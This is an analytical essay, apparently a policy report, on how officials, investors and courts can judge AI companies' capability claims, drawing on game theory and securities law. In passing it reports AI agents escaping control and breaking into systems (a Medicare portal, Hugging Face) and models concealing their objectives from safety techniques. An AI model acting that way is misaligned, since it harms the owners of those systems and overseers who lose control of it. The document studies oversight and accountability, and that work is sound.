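| The company's own safety staff | Justifies spending on safeguards | Keeps a model below a threshold that would require them |

Some people suspected that AI companies' warnings were a form of advertising even before Mythos. In April 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark praised Google DeepMind for being honest about the danger of AI systems with the wrong goals, and was perplexed that such statements drew so little attention. "Some people even think it's a form of galaxy brained marketing!" he wrote in *Import AI 407* (Clark, 2025). Clark co-founded Anthropic, which issues such warnings itself, so his surprise doesn't show that the suspicion is wrong.

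Other critics suspect large labs of wanting regulations that only companies with plenty of money, computing power and lawyers could satisfy. Some said so after Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI in September 2026 and OpenAI agreed, according to cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report. There is some evidence against this view, because Anthropic reportedly objected in the spring to mandatory government testing, which a company trying to keep out smaller rivals might have welcomed. But the testing plan could have delayed Anthropic's own releases by more than four months, so the objection may show only that Anthropic disliked this particular rule.

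The last row of the table matters because frontier labs mostly decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one of their safety thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* considers whether the model could meaningfully help people seeking to cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. It draws on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and the judgment of the company's own experts, and calls the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain". When estimates are that uncertain, staff who want to launch on time could choose a low one without writing anything they think is false. Nothing in the report suggests that Google's staff did so.

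None of these motives shows that a particular claim is wrong. Companies want investors to think their models are strong whether or not they are, so knowing that a company wants to impress investors doesn't help much in judging its model. It is more useful to ask whether a company with a weak model would also have found it worthwhile to make the same statement.

### True statements that mislead

A company can mislead readers using only true statements by choosing which ones to publish. This is called selective disclosure. Suppose a company runs its own model and an equally good rival on twenty tests. By chance, its own model will score higher on about ten. If the company publishes only those results, readers will see accurate scores but think its model always wins.

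Selective disclosure can also make a model look weaker than it is. A company could report that its model failed a dangerous task without mentioning that it stopped the test early. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million could have truthfully reported weaker results.

Ambiguous wording can also lead a company to overstate what its model did, as happened at OpenAI in October 2025. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks problems posed by Paul Erdős, many of them unsolved. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions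 to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil's post was soon gone, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologized, as Nusca (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

"Found solutions" is true only if it means that GPT-5 located them in the literature, not that it worked them out. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck had used the phrase despite knowing what GPT-5 had contributed. Weil went further by calling the problems "previously unsolved", which was false on either reading. The posts don't show why the claim grew. Weil may have exaggerated, or may have mistaken "listed as open" for "unsolved", which is easy to do.

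The correction took only days because the claim was about specific problems and the person who kept the list objected. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, a rival company, helped spread the correction by replying, "This is embarrassing." In May 2026 OpenAI announced a new result on a nearly 80-year-old problem, this time with supporting remarks from outside mathematicians, including Bloom, according to *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026). The earlier ridicule may have made the company more careful, though OpenAI also had a much better result to show.

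### How much an unchecked statement can convey

Bloom could check Weil's post, but outsiders can't check many other capability claims. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for a statement that the speaker can make freely and the listener cannot check. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that cheap talk can convey information even when the speaker has an interest in the outcome, and that it can convey more when the two sides want similar things.

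Wolitzky (2024) sets out the standard example in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, and it fits an AI company and an official quite well. The company knows the model's true ability, a number from 0 to 1, while the official considers every value equally likely. The official chooses a response and wants it to match the true ability. The company wants the response to be higher by a fixed amount *b*, its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wanted.

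Exact reports cannot be credible in this setting. If the official believed them, a company whose model has an ability of 0.5 and that has a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6. If the official learned to subtract 0.1, the company would report 0.7. But the company can credibly say which of a few broad ranges its model falls in, because claiming the next range up would lead the official to respond more strongly than even the company wants.

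With a bias of 0.1, for example, the company can say whether its model is below or above 0.3. The official responds with the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A company at 0.2 wants a response of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports "low". The boundary is at 0.3 because a company there wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses.

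The same reasoning gives the boundaries for any number of ranges. A company on a boundary must be indifferent between the responses on either side, so each range is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* ranges and the lowest has length *L*, their lengths add up to *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *L* must be positive, *N* ranges are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

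| Bias | Most ranges possible | Boundaries between ranges | Reduction in the official's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 1 | None | 0% |

At a bias of 0.25 the official learns nothing, even though the company wants a response only a quarter of the scale too high. These results describe the most the official can learn. At any bias there is also an equilibrium in which the company's words carry no information and the official ignores them.

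With a bias of 0.02, the lowest range covers 4% of the scale and the highest covers 36%. A company that wants to look strong can therefore be more precise about weakness than about strength. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic, for example, wrote that Mythos Preview had failed to exploit any of the remotely triggerable Linux flaws it found. By this logic, that statement deserved more trust than a general claim that the model was powerful. For a company that wants to look harmless, admissions of danger are more informative than claims of weakness.

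This assumes that the official knows the size and direction of the bias. Nobody has measured either for a frontier lab, and the table of motives suggests that the direction may change with the listener. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the listener is unsure how biased the speaker is, and a speaker whose interests match the listener's can reveal low values exactly but not high ones. So an official who doesn't know the size of the bias may still reasonably trust admissions of weakness, as long as they are fairly sure of its direction.

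The company also loses from its own bias. In this example, vagueness raises the company's average loss by as much as it raises the official's. Before the company knows how good its model will be, it would therefore want a way to commit to telling the truth. So companies may sometimes want outside testing for selfish reasons.

A company's comparison of its own products can be more believable than general praise for them. Wolitzky gives an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good it sells. Praising both would be pointless, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. OpenAI's report that its agents did much better at watching training runs than at writing code to serve models is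 this kind of comparison. But the result depends on the seller not caring which good it sells. A lab that earned much more from coding tools than from anything else would be tempted to say that its model was best at coding, whether or not it was.

### What silence conveys

In what game theorists call cheap talk, a company can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with situations in which speakers can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Lean proofs and test results from outside bodies are examples of such evidence.

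In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that when a company can publish results that anyone can check, its silence can reveal that they are poor. Suppose every company has a test score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely, and can publish it for free. If outsiders assume that silent companies scored an average of 50, every company above 50 publishes. Outsiders then realize that the silent companies scored below 50 and lower their estimate to 25, so companies between 25 and 50 publish as well. This process, known as unraveling, continues until only companies that scored 0 have nothing to gain from publishing.

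If unraveling worked reliably for AI, governments would have little need for disclosure laws, because they could treat a missing test result as a bad one. For a dangerous ability, where companies want low scores, they could assume that a company that didn't publish its score had a dangerous model.

Publishing evidence of what a model can do often does harm. Publishing Anthropic's withheld exploits would have helped criminals, and a detailed account of how a model reached its score may help rivals. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) offers a theory of why managers reveal some of what they know and withhold the rest, even when they could prove all of it.

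*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that unraveling can also stop when publishing costs nothing, if outsiders are unsure whether a company has any evidence to publish. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that one company in four never ran the test. Of twelve companies, three then have no score, and on average three of the other nine score below about 33. Those three can stay silent and pass for untested companies. The six silent companies would average about 33, because the untested ones would average 50 and the low scorers about 17. Outsiders therefore assume that a silent company would score about 33, so a company that scored lower has no reason to publish.

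In June 2026, for example, one of OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's November article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Australian officials could infer nothing from OpenAI's silence in July and August because they did not know there was anything to disclose.

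It is not clear from the dates why OpenAI took so long. The company may have wanted to hide the breach, may have been investigating it, or may not have known about it. The last is plausible because OpenAI was also slow to realize that its own test had caused the July break-in at Hugging Face. To judge the company's conduct, an outsider would need to know when its staff first learned that an agent had entered the portal. Waiting three months after that would be hard to excuse.

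Governments can make silence more informative by requiring every developer to run a particular test, even if publishing the result is optional, because a silent company could no longer pretend that it had no result. Penalties for silence, however, could reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, the seller discloses less often as the damages increase, probably because the buyers receive the damages and will therefore pay more for an asset sold without disclosure. A fine paid to the state should not have that effect.

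### Speaking to investors and regulators at once

AI companies usually publish their claims to everyone at once. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies a speaker who wants different things from two listeners, for example a firm that wants a high bond rating and low wage demands. In private, the firm would tell the rating agency that profits were high and the union that they were low, so neither should believe it. In public, an exaggeration that helps with one listener hurts with the other, so the firm may do best by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline".

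An AI company may be in a similar position between investors and regulators. Suppose that being believed strong brings a company 5 from investors but also brings scrutiny, and that a company believed weak gets nothing and pays nothing. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Cost of scrutiny | Strong company's gain from claiming strength | Weak company's gain from claiming strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
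| 2 for every company | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 2 = 3 | All claim strength |
| 2 if strong, 6 if weak | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 6 = −1 | Only strong companies claim it |
| 7 if strong, 6 if weak | 5 − 7 = −2 | 5 − 6 = −1 | Nobody claims it |

If the scrutiny that follows a capability claim costs every company the same small amount, outsiders learn nothing from the claim, and investors who notice this will stop paying for it. If scrutiny would cost a company with a weak model more than it would gain from the claim, investors can believe the claim without testing the model themselves.

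Scrutiny might cost a weak company more because examiners could expose its exaggeration. Suppose its cost of 6 is made up of the usual 2 and another 4 that it pays only if it is caught. If examiners catch only half of the weak companies that claim to be strong, the average cost is 4. That is less than the 5 they gain from investors, so weak companies will go back to claiming strength. To deter them in this example, examiners have to catch more than three in four. An underfunded testing body could therefore catch some exaggerations and still leave companies' claims no more believable than before.

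In the bottom row, scrutiny is so burdensome that strong companies keep quiet too. If a regulator imposed long delays on every model described as dangerous, companies might describe fewer models that way without making them any safer.

A second listener can also make honest communication harder. Farrell and Gibbons use the term "subversion" for cases like that of a firm that could speak credibly to investors in private but not when a potential rival is also listening. If the firm cares more about keeping the rival out than about raising money, it will say whatever discourages the rival, so investors can no longer trust its public statements. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, a laboratory experiment by Battaglini and Makarov, found clear evidence that adding a second audience changed how senders communicated with the first.

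Private briefings, such as the one Anthropic gave US officials before the Mythos launch, are not necessarily more or less honest than public announcements. Officials who receive a briefing could compare it with what the company tells its investors.

#### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind gave rather different accounts of its progress in October and November 2026. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

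On November 29 the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's new chief. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also credited it with the faster launch schedule, but did not claim that the process runs without people.

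AI could be doing much of the work of developing new models while overall progress stays steady, for instance because each improvement is harder to find than the last. "Recursive self-improvement" is also a broad term, which by Faisal's description covers help with designing models, tuning their settings, generating training data and fixing bugs. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but they were variants that balanced speed and depth differently, so the releases are weak evidence that ability was growing faster.

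The explanations for Argon, one of those four models, are harder to reconcile. In October Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to computing power and organization, but in November Kavukcuoglu gave AI much of the credit for the quality of the whole series.

The difference could reflect the audience. In the same interview, Kavukcuoglu said that leading in AI was the company's "top priority" (موريس, 2026, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, an Arabic version of the Financial Times article). A company in a race has reason to tell investors that it is speeding up and to tell people worried about losing control of AI that it isn't. This is only a guess about motive. Kavukcuoglu may have had a different period in mind, or may have spoken more loosely in conversation than his colleagues wrote. The October account probably deserves more weight because it included measurements,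 although Google made them itself.

### Whether withholding Mythos was a costly signal

A company can also try to make its claims believable by giving something up. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how this works using the example of education. Employers can treat a degree as evidence that a worker is able, even if the worker learned nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get one. If everyone could get a degree equally easily, everyone would, and employers couldn't use it to identify able workers.

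Anthropic gave up revenue by keeping Mythos Preview off general sale, but this is weak evidence that the company believed its own warning. Under Spence's test, a signal is credible when it costs less for those who have the quality it is meant to show. Withholding a strong model costs more than withholding a weak one, because the strong model would earn more. A company with a disappointing model could therefore keep it back at little cost and call it too dangerous to sell.

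A sacrifice can still be informative if being believed is worth enough more to a company with a strong model than to one with a weak model. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2005) builds on earlier work showing that people can sometimes communicate more by publicly destroying some of their own money than by words alone. Suppose a company that withholds its model loses 3 if the model is strong and 1 if it is weak, and either company gains 4 from being believed. Both would withhold, and outsiders would learn nothing. But if users were going to expose a weak model within weeks, being believed might be worth only 0.5 to the company that made it. That company would then be better off selling the model, and only a company with a strong model would withhold.

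On this reasoning, Anthropic made its claim more credible by giving access to AISI and to its launch partners, including Google, a direct competitor. A company that knew its model was weak would have been foolish to let them try it, whether or not it sold the model to the public.

The access is evidence that the model was strong, but it doesn't show why Anthropic kept the model off the market. Caution is one possible reason, but the company may also have wanted publicity or lacked the computing power to serve many customers.

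Anthropic's April announcement brought publicity but also scrutiny. The company could not have foreseen the June directive that took its newest models off the market, so the directive is little evidence of what the company intended in April. It does show that a reputation for dangerous models can lose a company money.

If Anthropic was short of computing power, it gave up less by withholding the model than it seemed, because it could not have served all the customers anyway. Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS estimated that a full attack attempt with Mythos Preview would cost about five times as much as one with other leading models. This is consistent with the model being expensive to run, though the price may also reflect what customers were willing to pay. Anthropic could have offered up to $100 million in free use despite a shortage. At the BIS estimate of $5,000 to $10,000 per attempt,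 that would pay for only 10,000 to 20,000 attempts, probably far fewer than a general release would have brought.

Later releases don't settle the question either. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale 16 days after the Mythos announcement, with limits on some security work, which suggests that a model of roughly this strength could be released with restrictions instead of withheld. But Mythos Preview was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, so Anthropic had more reason for caution. Anthropic released the newer Fable 5 to the public in June, which fits equally well with having spent the spring building safeguards or acquiring chips.

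Anthropic's internal records, which are not public, could help separate these explanations. They would show how much computing capacity the company expected to have in April, and whether it had planned a general release before it saw the results of its security tests. The motives are also compatible, since a company can be worried about its model, short of chips and pleased with the attention all at once. Officials deciding in April how to protect banks did not need to know Anthropic's motives, because AISI's results meant the same thing either way.

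## How investors, securities regulators and courts treat capability claims

Officials had AISI's test results within a week of the Mythos announcement, but investors rarely wait that long to act on a capability claim. They can trade within minutes, and prices move whether or not anyone has tested the model.

### Prices move before anyone checks

On January 27, 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, about $589 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any US company. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 3.1%. A week earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that scored close to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests. News outlets reported that DeepSeek had trained it for under $6 million. If a strong model cost so little to train, AI companies might need far fewer of Nvidia's chips.

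The cost figure was a month old and was for a different model. DeepSeek had published it in December 2024 in its technical report on V3, the base model for R1. The company multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. DeepSeek wrote that the total left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1.

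Outsiders could not audit DeepSeek's cost figure for V3, but they could check whether it was plausible. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Spread over the reported chip hours, that is about 330 trillion operations per second per chip, a third of the chip's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That rate made the figure believable as the cost of one training run. Investors who took it for the cost of developing such a model from scratch were badly misled, though DeepSeek had stated the figure's limits in its report.

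Days after Nvidia's shares fell, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that R1's additional training had cost $294,000. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the day after the fall, and in July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion. The recovery doesn't prove that the sellers were wrong about DeepSeek, because cheaper models may lead people to use more AI and therefore more chips.

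Share prices fell twice in February 2026 after product announcements from Anthropic. On February 3, days after the company released add-ons for its Claude Cowork agent, including one for legal work, Thomson Reuters shares fell about 16% and LegalZoom shares almost 20%. A Goldman Sachs basket of US software shares fell 6%. Software shares had already been falling in January, partly because of disappointing results from companies such as SAP, so the add-ons were not the only cause.

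On February 20 Anthropic announced a limited preview of Claude Code Security, a tool that looks for flaws in source code. CrowdStrike's shares fell about 8% and Okta's about 9%. CrowdStrike's main business is detecting intruders on running computers and Okta's is managing logins, not checking source code. Investors may have been reacting to what Anthropic might sell next, or selling a sector that was already out of favor.

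Investors can reasonably sell before checking a claim. If a claim would cut a company's value by 40% if true, and investors think it has a 20% chance of being true, they should mark the shares down by 8% immediately. But an 80% chance of a 10% loss would also produce an 8% fall, so an official can't work out from the price how likely investors think the claim is.

### What the Bank of England warned about

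By November 2026 the Bank of England was worried about what would happen if investors changed their minds about AI as a whole. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, described "repeated swings in investors' expectations" about AI companies' future earnings, and said that uncertainty over how much AI investment would turn into earnings had made asset prices more volatile. According to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the report, share prices still looked high on some measures despite recent falls, and depended heavily on technology companies delivering the profits investors expected from AI.

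Borrowing makes the problem worse. The Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). It warned that these commitments could become harder to meet if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. Large losses on shares could also force investors to sell other assets, including government bonds. The week before the report, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices then partly recovered.

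The Bank's warning is about earnings, though it did not predict that profits would disappoint. Testing a model's abilities would only partly address that warning, because a model can do everything its developer claims and still make little money, for example if a rival offers something similar for less. Nvidia's shares fell in 2025 because investors believed a claim about a good, cheap model, so confirming that claim would not have reassured them.

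### When a capability claim breaks securities law

The main US rule against securities fraud, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC or an investor suing under this rule must show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Investors must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

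The rule also covers half-truths, meaning statements that mislead because the speaker left something out. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over silence alone under this part of the rule. A lab can therefore keep all its test results private without violating it. But if it publishes only the tests its model won, investors could argue that it had to mention the others.

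Companies sued by investors have two common defenses. One is that the statement was puffery, or sales talk too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The other is a 1995 law that protects forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. The law protects a company if it identified the statement as forward-looking and included meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or if the investors cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false.

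The protection for forecasts applies only in private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring a case. It covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it excludes initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells its shares to the public.

The table applies these rules to three invented sentences, assuming that each would matter to investors.

| Invented sentence | In a listed company's press release | In an IPO prospectus |
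|---|---|---|
| "Our model solves 90% of the problems on this coding test." | Unlawful if the company knows the true figure is 60% | The company is liable even if the error was honest |
| "Our model is a giant leap in intelligence." | Probably puffery | Probably puffery |
| "By 2028 our model will do the work of a senior engineer." | Protected from private suits if it comes with meaningful warnings | No protection under the 1995 law, though courts still consider nearby warnings |

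The first sentence could mislead even if it were true. A company might have reached 90% by letting the model try each problem ten times, which a reader would not guess. The third sentence would be riskier if the company added that it was "on track", because that is partly a claim about the present. Managers could not easily defend that statement as a forecast if their engineers had told them the project was failing.

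Kevin Weil's post about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems was a false statement of fact, but it would have been a weak basis for a securities case. Weil may have believed what he wrote, OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, and an investor would have struggled to show that a post corrected within days caused a loss.

### The SEC's cases over false claims about AI

The SEC has brought several cases against companies that exaggerated their use of AI, but the claims in those cases were much simpler than those about Mythos. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers. Delphia had said it used clients' data and machine learning to pick investments, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither firm admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

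Presto Automation, a listed company, sold a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had not disclosed that another company supplied the technology in its early units. It also found that Presto had later claimed its own version eliminated human order-taking, when people were still helping with the great majority of orders. The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law but did not fine it, citing the company's finances and cooperation.

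The most serious accusations concern Nate, a shopping app. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. The SEC alleged that he raised over $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to prosecutors, the true rate of automation was effectively zero, and contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere entered the orders by hand. Nate was a private company, so frontier labs could also face fraud charges over what they tell investors before they go public.

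In all four cases the SEC could compare a public claim with what the company was doing, without measuring how good an advanced model was. It might not have to measure that in a case against a frontier lab either, because internal test results and messages would show whether staff knew that a published claim was wrong. But a lab that honestly overestimated its model would have a good defense under Rule 10b-5, even though the public had heard a false claim.

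#### Cases that reach the frontier labs

As of early December 2026, the SEC appears to have brought no public case over a frontier lab's capability claims. The cases these labs have faced concern safety and rest mostly on consumer law. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) described an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026) reported that by mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records of safety incidents. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively".

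California's suit against OpenAI comes closest to testing a lab's public statements against its records. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate and missed signs that agents had escaped before the Hugging Face attack.

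OpenAI could argue that a phrase like "robust monitoring" is only puffery, but that would be harder to argue about a specific assurance that staff were watching the tests. The case has already produced some information, since the state says its count of more than 80 escapes came from OpenAI itself. But the state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. Even an attorney general with subpoena power can take months to get the records needed to check a claim.

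### What changed when Anthropic sold shares

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of the documents for an IPO. The notice included little else, because securities law restricts what companies can tell investors before they file publicly. Such a company can still give customers the factual product information it normally publishes, but this exemption does not cover forecasts.

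Anthropic published its IPO filing on October 26 and amended it in November. Its shares began trading on November 19. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) that the shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows. Investors were eager to own the company, but most had no better way to check its claims about unreleased models than they had in April.

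The SEC does not verify capability claims for investors when it reviews a company's registration statement. Its staff ask companies to clarify or add information, but they don't test products. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

A false claim costs a company more if it appears in the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can recover losses caused by a material misstatement there without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. The offer price was about $83. If the shares had fallen to $60 when investors sued over a false statement, Anthropic could owe up to $23 a share, less any part of the fall it could prove had other causes. If the shares fell in a week like the one before the Bank of England's report, Anthropic could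 attribute much of the fall to the wider market.

Under Section 11, the banks that sell the shares can also be liable for misstatements unless they show that they investigated reasonably, so they have a reason to check what the company says. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among the banks on Anthropic's offering, and Morgan Stanley was also among those working with Mythos Preview, or preparing to, in April. A bank in that position could have learned a good deal about the model, though any findings would not normally become public.

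As a listed company, Anthropic must publish regular reports certified by its top executives. Auditors examine the financial statements but not claims about what a model can do. If the company gives material information to analysts or shareholders who might trade on it, it generally has to publish that information too. The rule does not normally cover private briefings to government officials, like the one before the Mythos launch. Anthropic can now use the 1995 law's protection for forecasts, so in one respect it has more legal freedom to make bold predictions than it had in its prospectus.

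#### How to read a risk factor

Companies selling shares have to list the main risks to their business. Anthropic's list took up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 filing, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

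Lawyers have good reason to include even unlikely risks, because a warning helps the company if investors sue later. The inclusion of extinction in the list is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks it is. The statement about concealment is more informative because it describes something that the company says has already happened and that is unwelcome news for customers.

A risk factor can also mislead by presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. Anthropic warned that misaligned behavior in internal use could "result in models operating outside of our intended controls". By then, news outlets had reported that a Claude model had submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Investors suing over the word "could" would have to show that it was misleading despite those reports and anything else Anthropic disclosed in the filing.

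### The suit that uses the companies' own warnings

On November 12, a week before Anthropic's shares began trading, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's use of property such as computer systems. The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and developing superintelligence (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). No defendant had responded in court by the day after the filing.

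The groups first have to show that they can sue, because California requires private plaintiffs under this law to have lost money or property. The groups say they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a medical association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy, which strengthens this part of their case.

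Much of the evidence comes from the companies' leaders. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". They also cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". The plaintiffs agree with these warnings, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

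A judge can consider these statements because the rules of evidence generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own words against it. The statements are good evidence that the companies knew people might get hurt, which would matter if a company later said it could not have foreseen an accident.

These remarks are much weaker evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Altman spoke almost four years before GPT-2, so his remark can't reflect anything OpenAI later learned from its models. Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, long before SpaceX had an AI business. Amodei gave a personal estimate for AI as a whole, without defining "really, really badly" precisely enough to test it. A court should give such a number less weight than an engineer's measured failure rate.

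The plaintiffs also slightly overstate one of Anthropic's warnings. They say Anthropic stated that an AI catastrophe could cause so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. In the passage Nolan quotes, Anthropic wrote that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity. Both versions describe how large the harm could be without giving a probability.

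Even a judge who accepted Amodei's 25% would need to know how much an order would reduce it. If developers in other countries would build similar systems a year later, stopping five American companies might lower the risk only slightly. But a pause could lower it a lot if researchers used the time to learn how to control the models. The quotations don't help decide between these possibilities.

The plaintiffs have better evidence in the incidents they describe, including OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and its agent's entry into an Australian health database. These events happened, and company logs could show what the agents did, when staff noticed and which safeguards failed. The incidents could justify an order to improve testing and monitoring more easily than an order to stop development entirely, because most of them caused limited harm and better isolation might have prevented some.

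The companies will have to answer carefully. If Anthropic told the judge that its warnings were idle speculation, investors could ask why it had put them in a prospectus. It could avoid the contradiction by arguing that the risks are real but that Congress, not a California court, should decide whether to halt the industry. If the plaintiffs succeed mainly because executives spoke openly about danger, other executives may say less in interviews. But they would have less freedom to leave known risks out of a prospectus, because an important omission there can make the company liable.

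## The cost of acting too soon and the cost of waiting

A court can spend years deciding whether a company's warnings were justified, but a bank supervisor who hears that a new model can break into most software may have to respond within days, before anyone has tested the claim. Acting on a false claim could waste a lot of money on precautions, while waiting when the claim is true could give attackers time to break in.

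A simple rule from decision theory for weighing these two mistakes is to act when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the claim is true, *L* is the loss that acting would prevent if it is true, and *C* is the cost of acting. *L* is usually less than the total damage. If a bank's precautions would stop only half the harm from an attack, *L* is that half.

### A worked example

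The numbers in this example are invented. Before any announcement, officials think there is a 10% chance that a company has a model able to write working attacks on most banks' software. A company with such a model would announce it 90% of the time. A company without one would make the same announcement 30% of the time, by mistake or because it gains from looking strong.

Out of 100 such companies, 10 would have the model and 9 of those would announce it. Of the 90 without it, 27 would make the announcement anyway. So 9 of the 36 announcements would be true, and hearing one should raise the officials' estimate of the probability that a company has the model from 10% to 25%.

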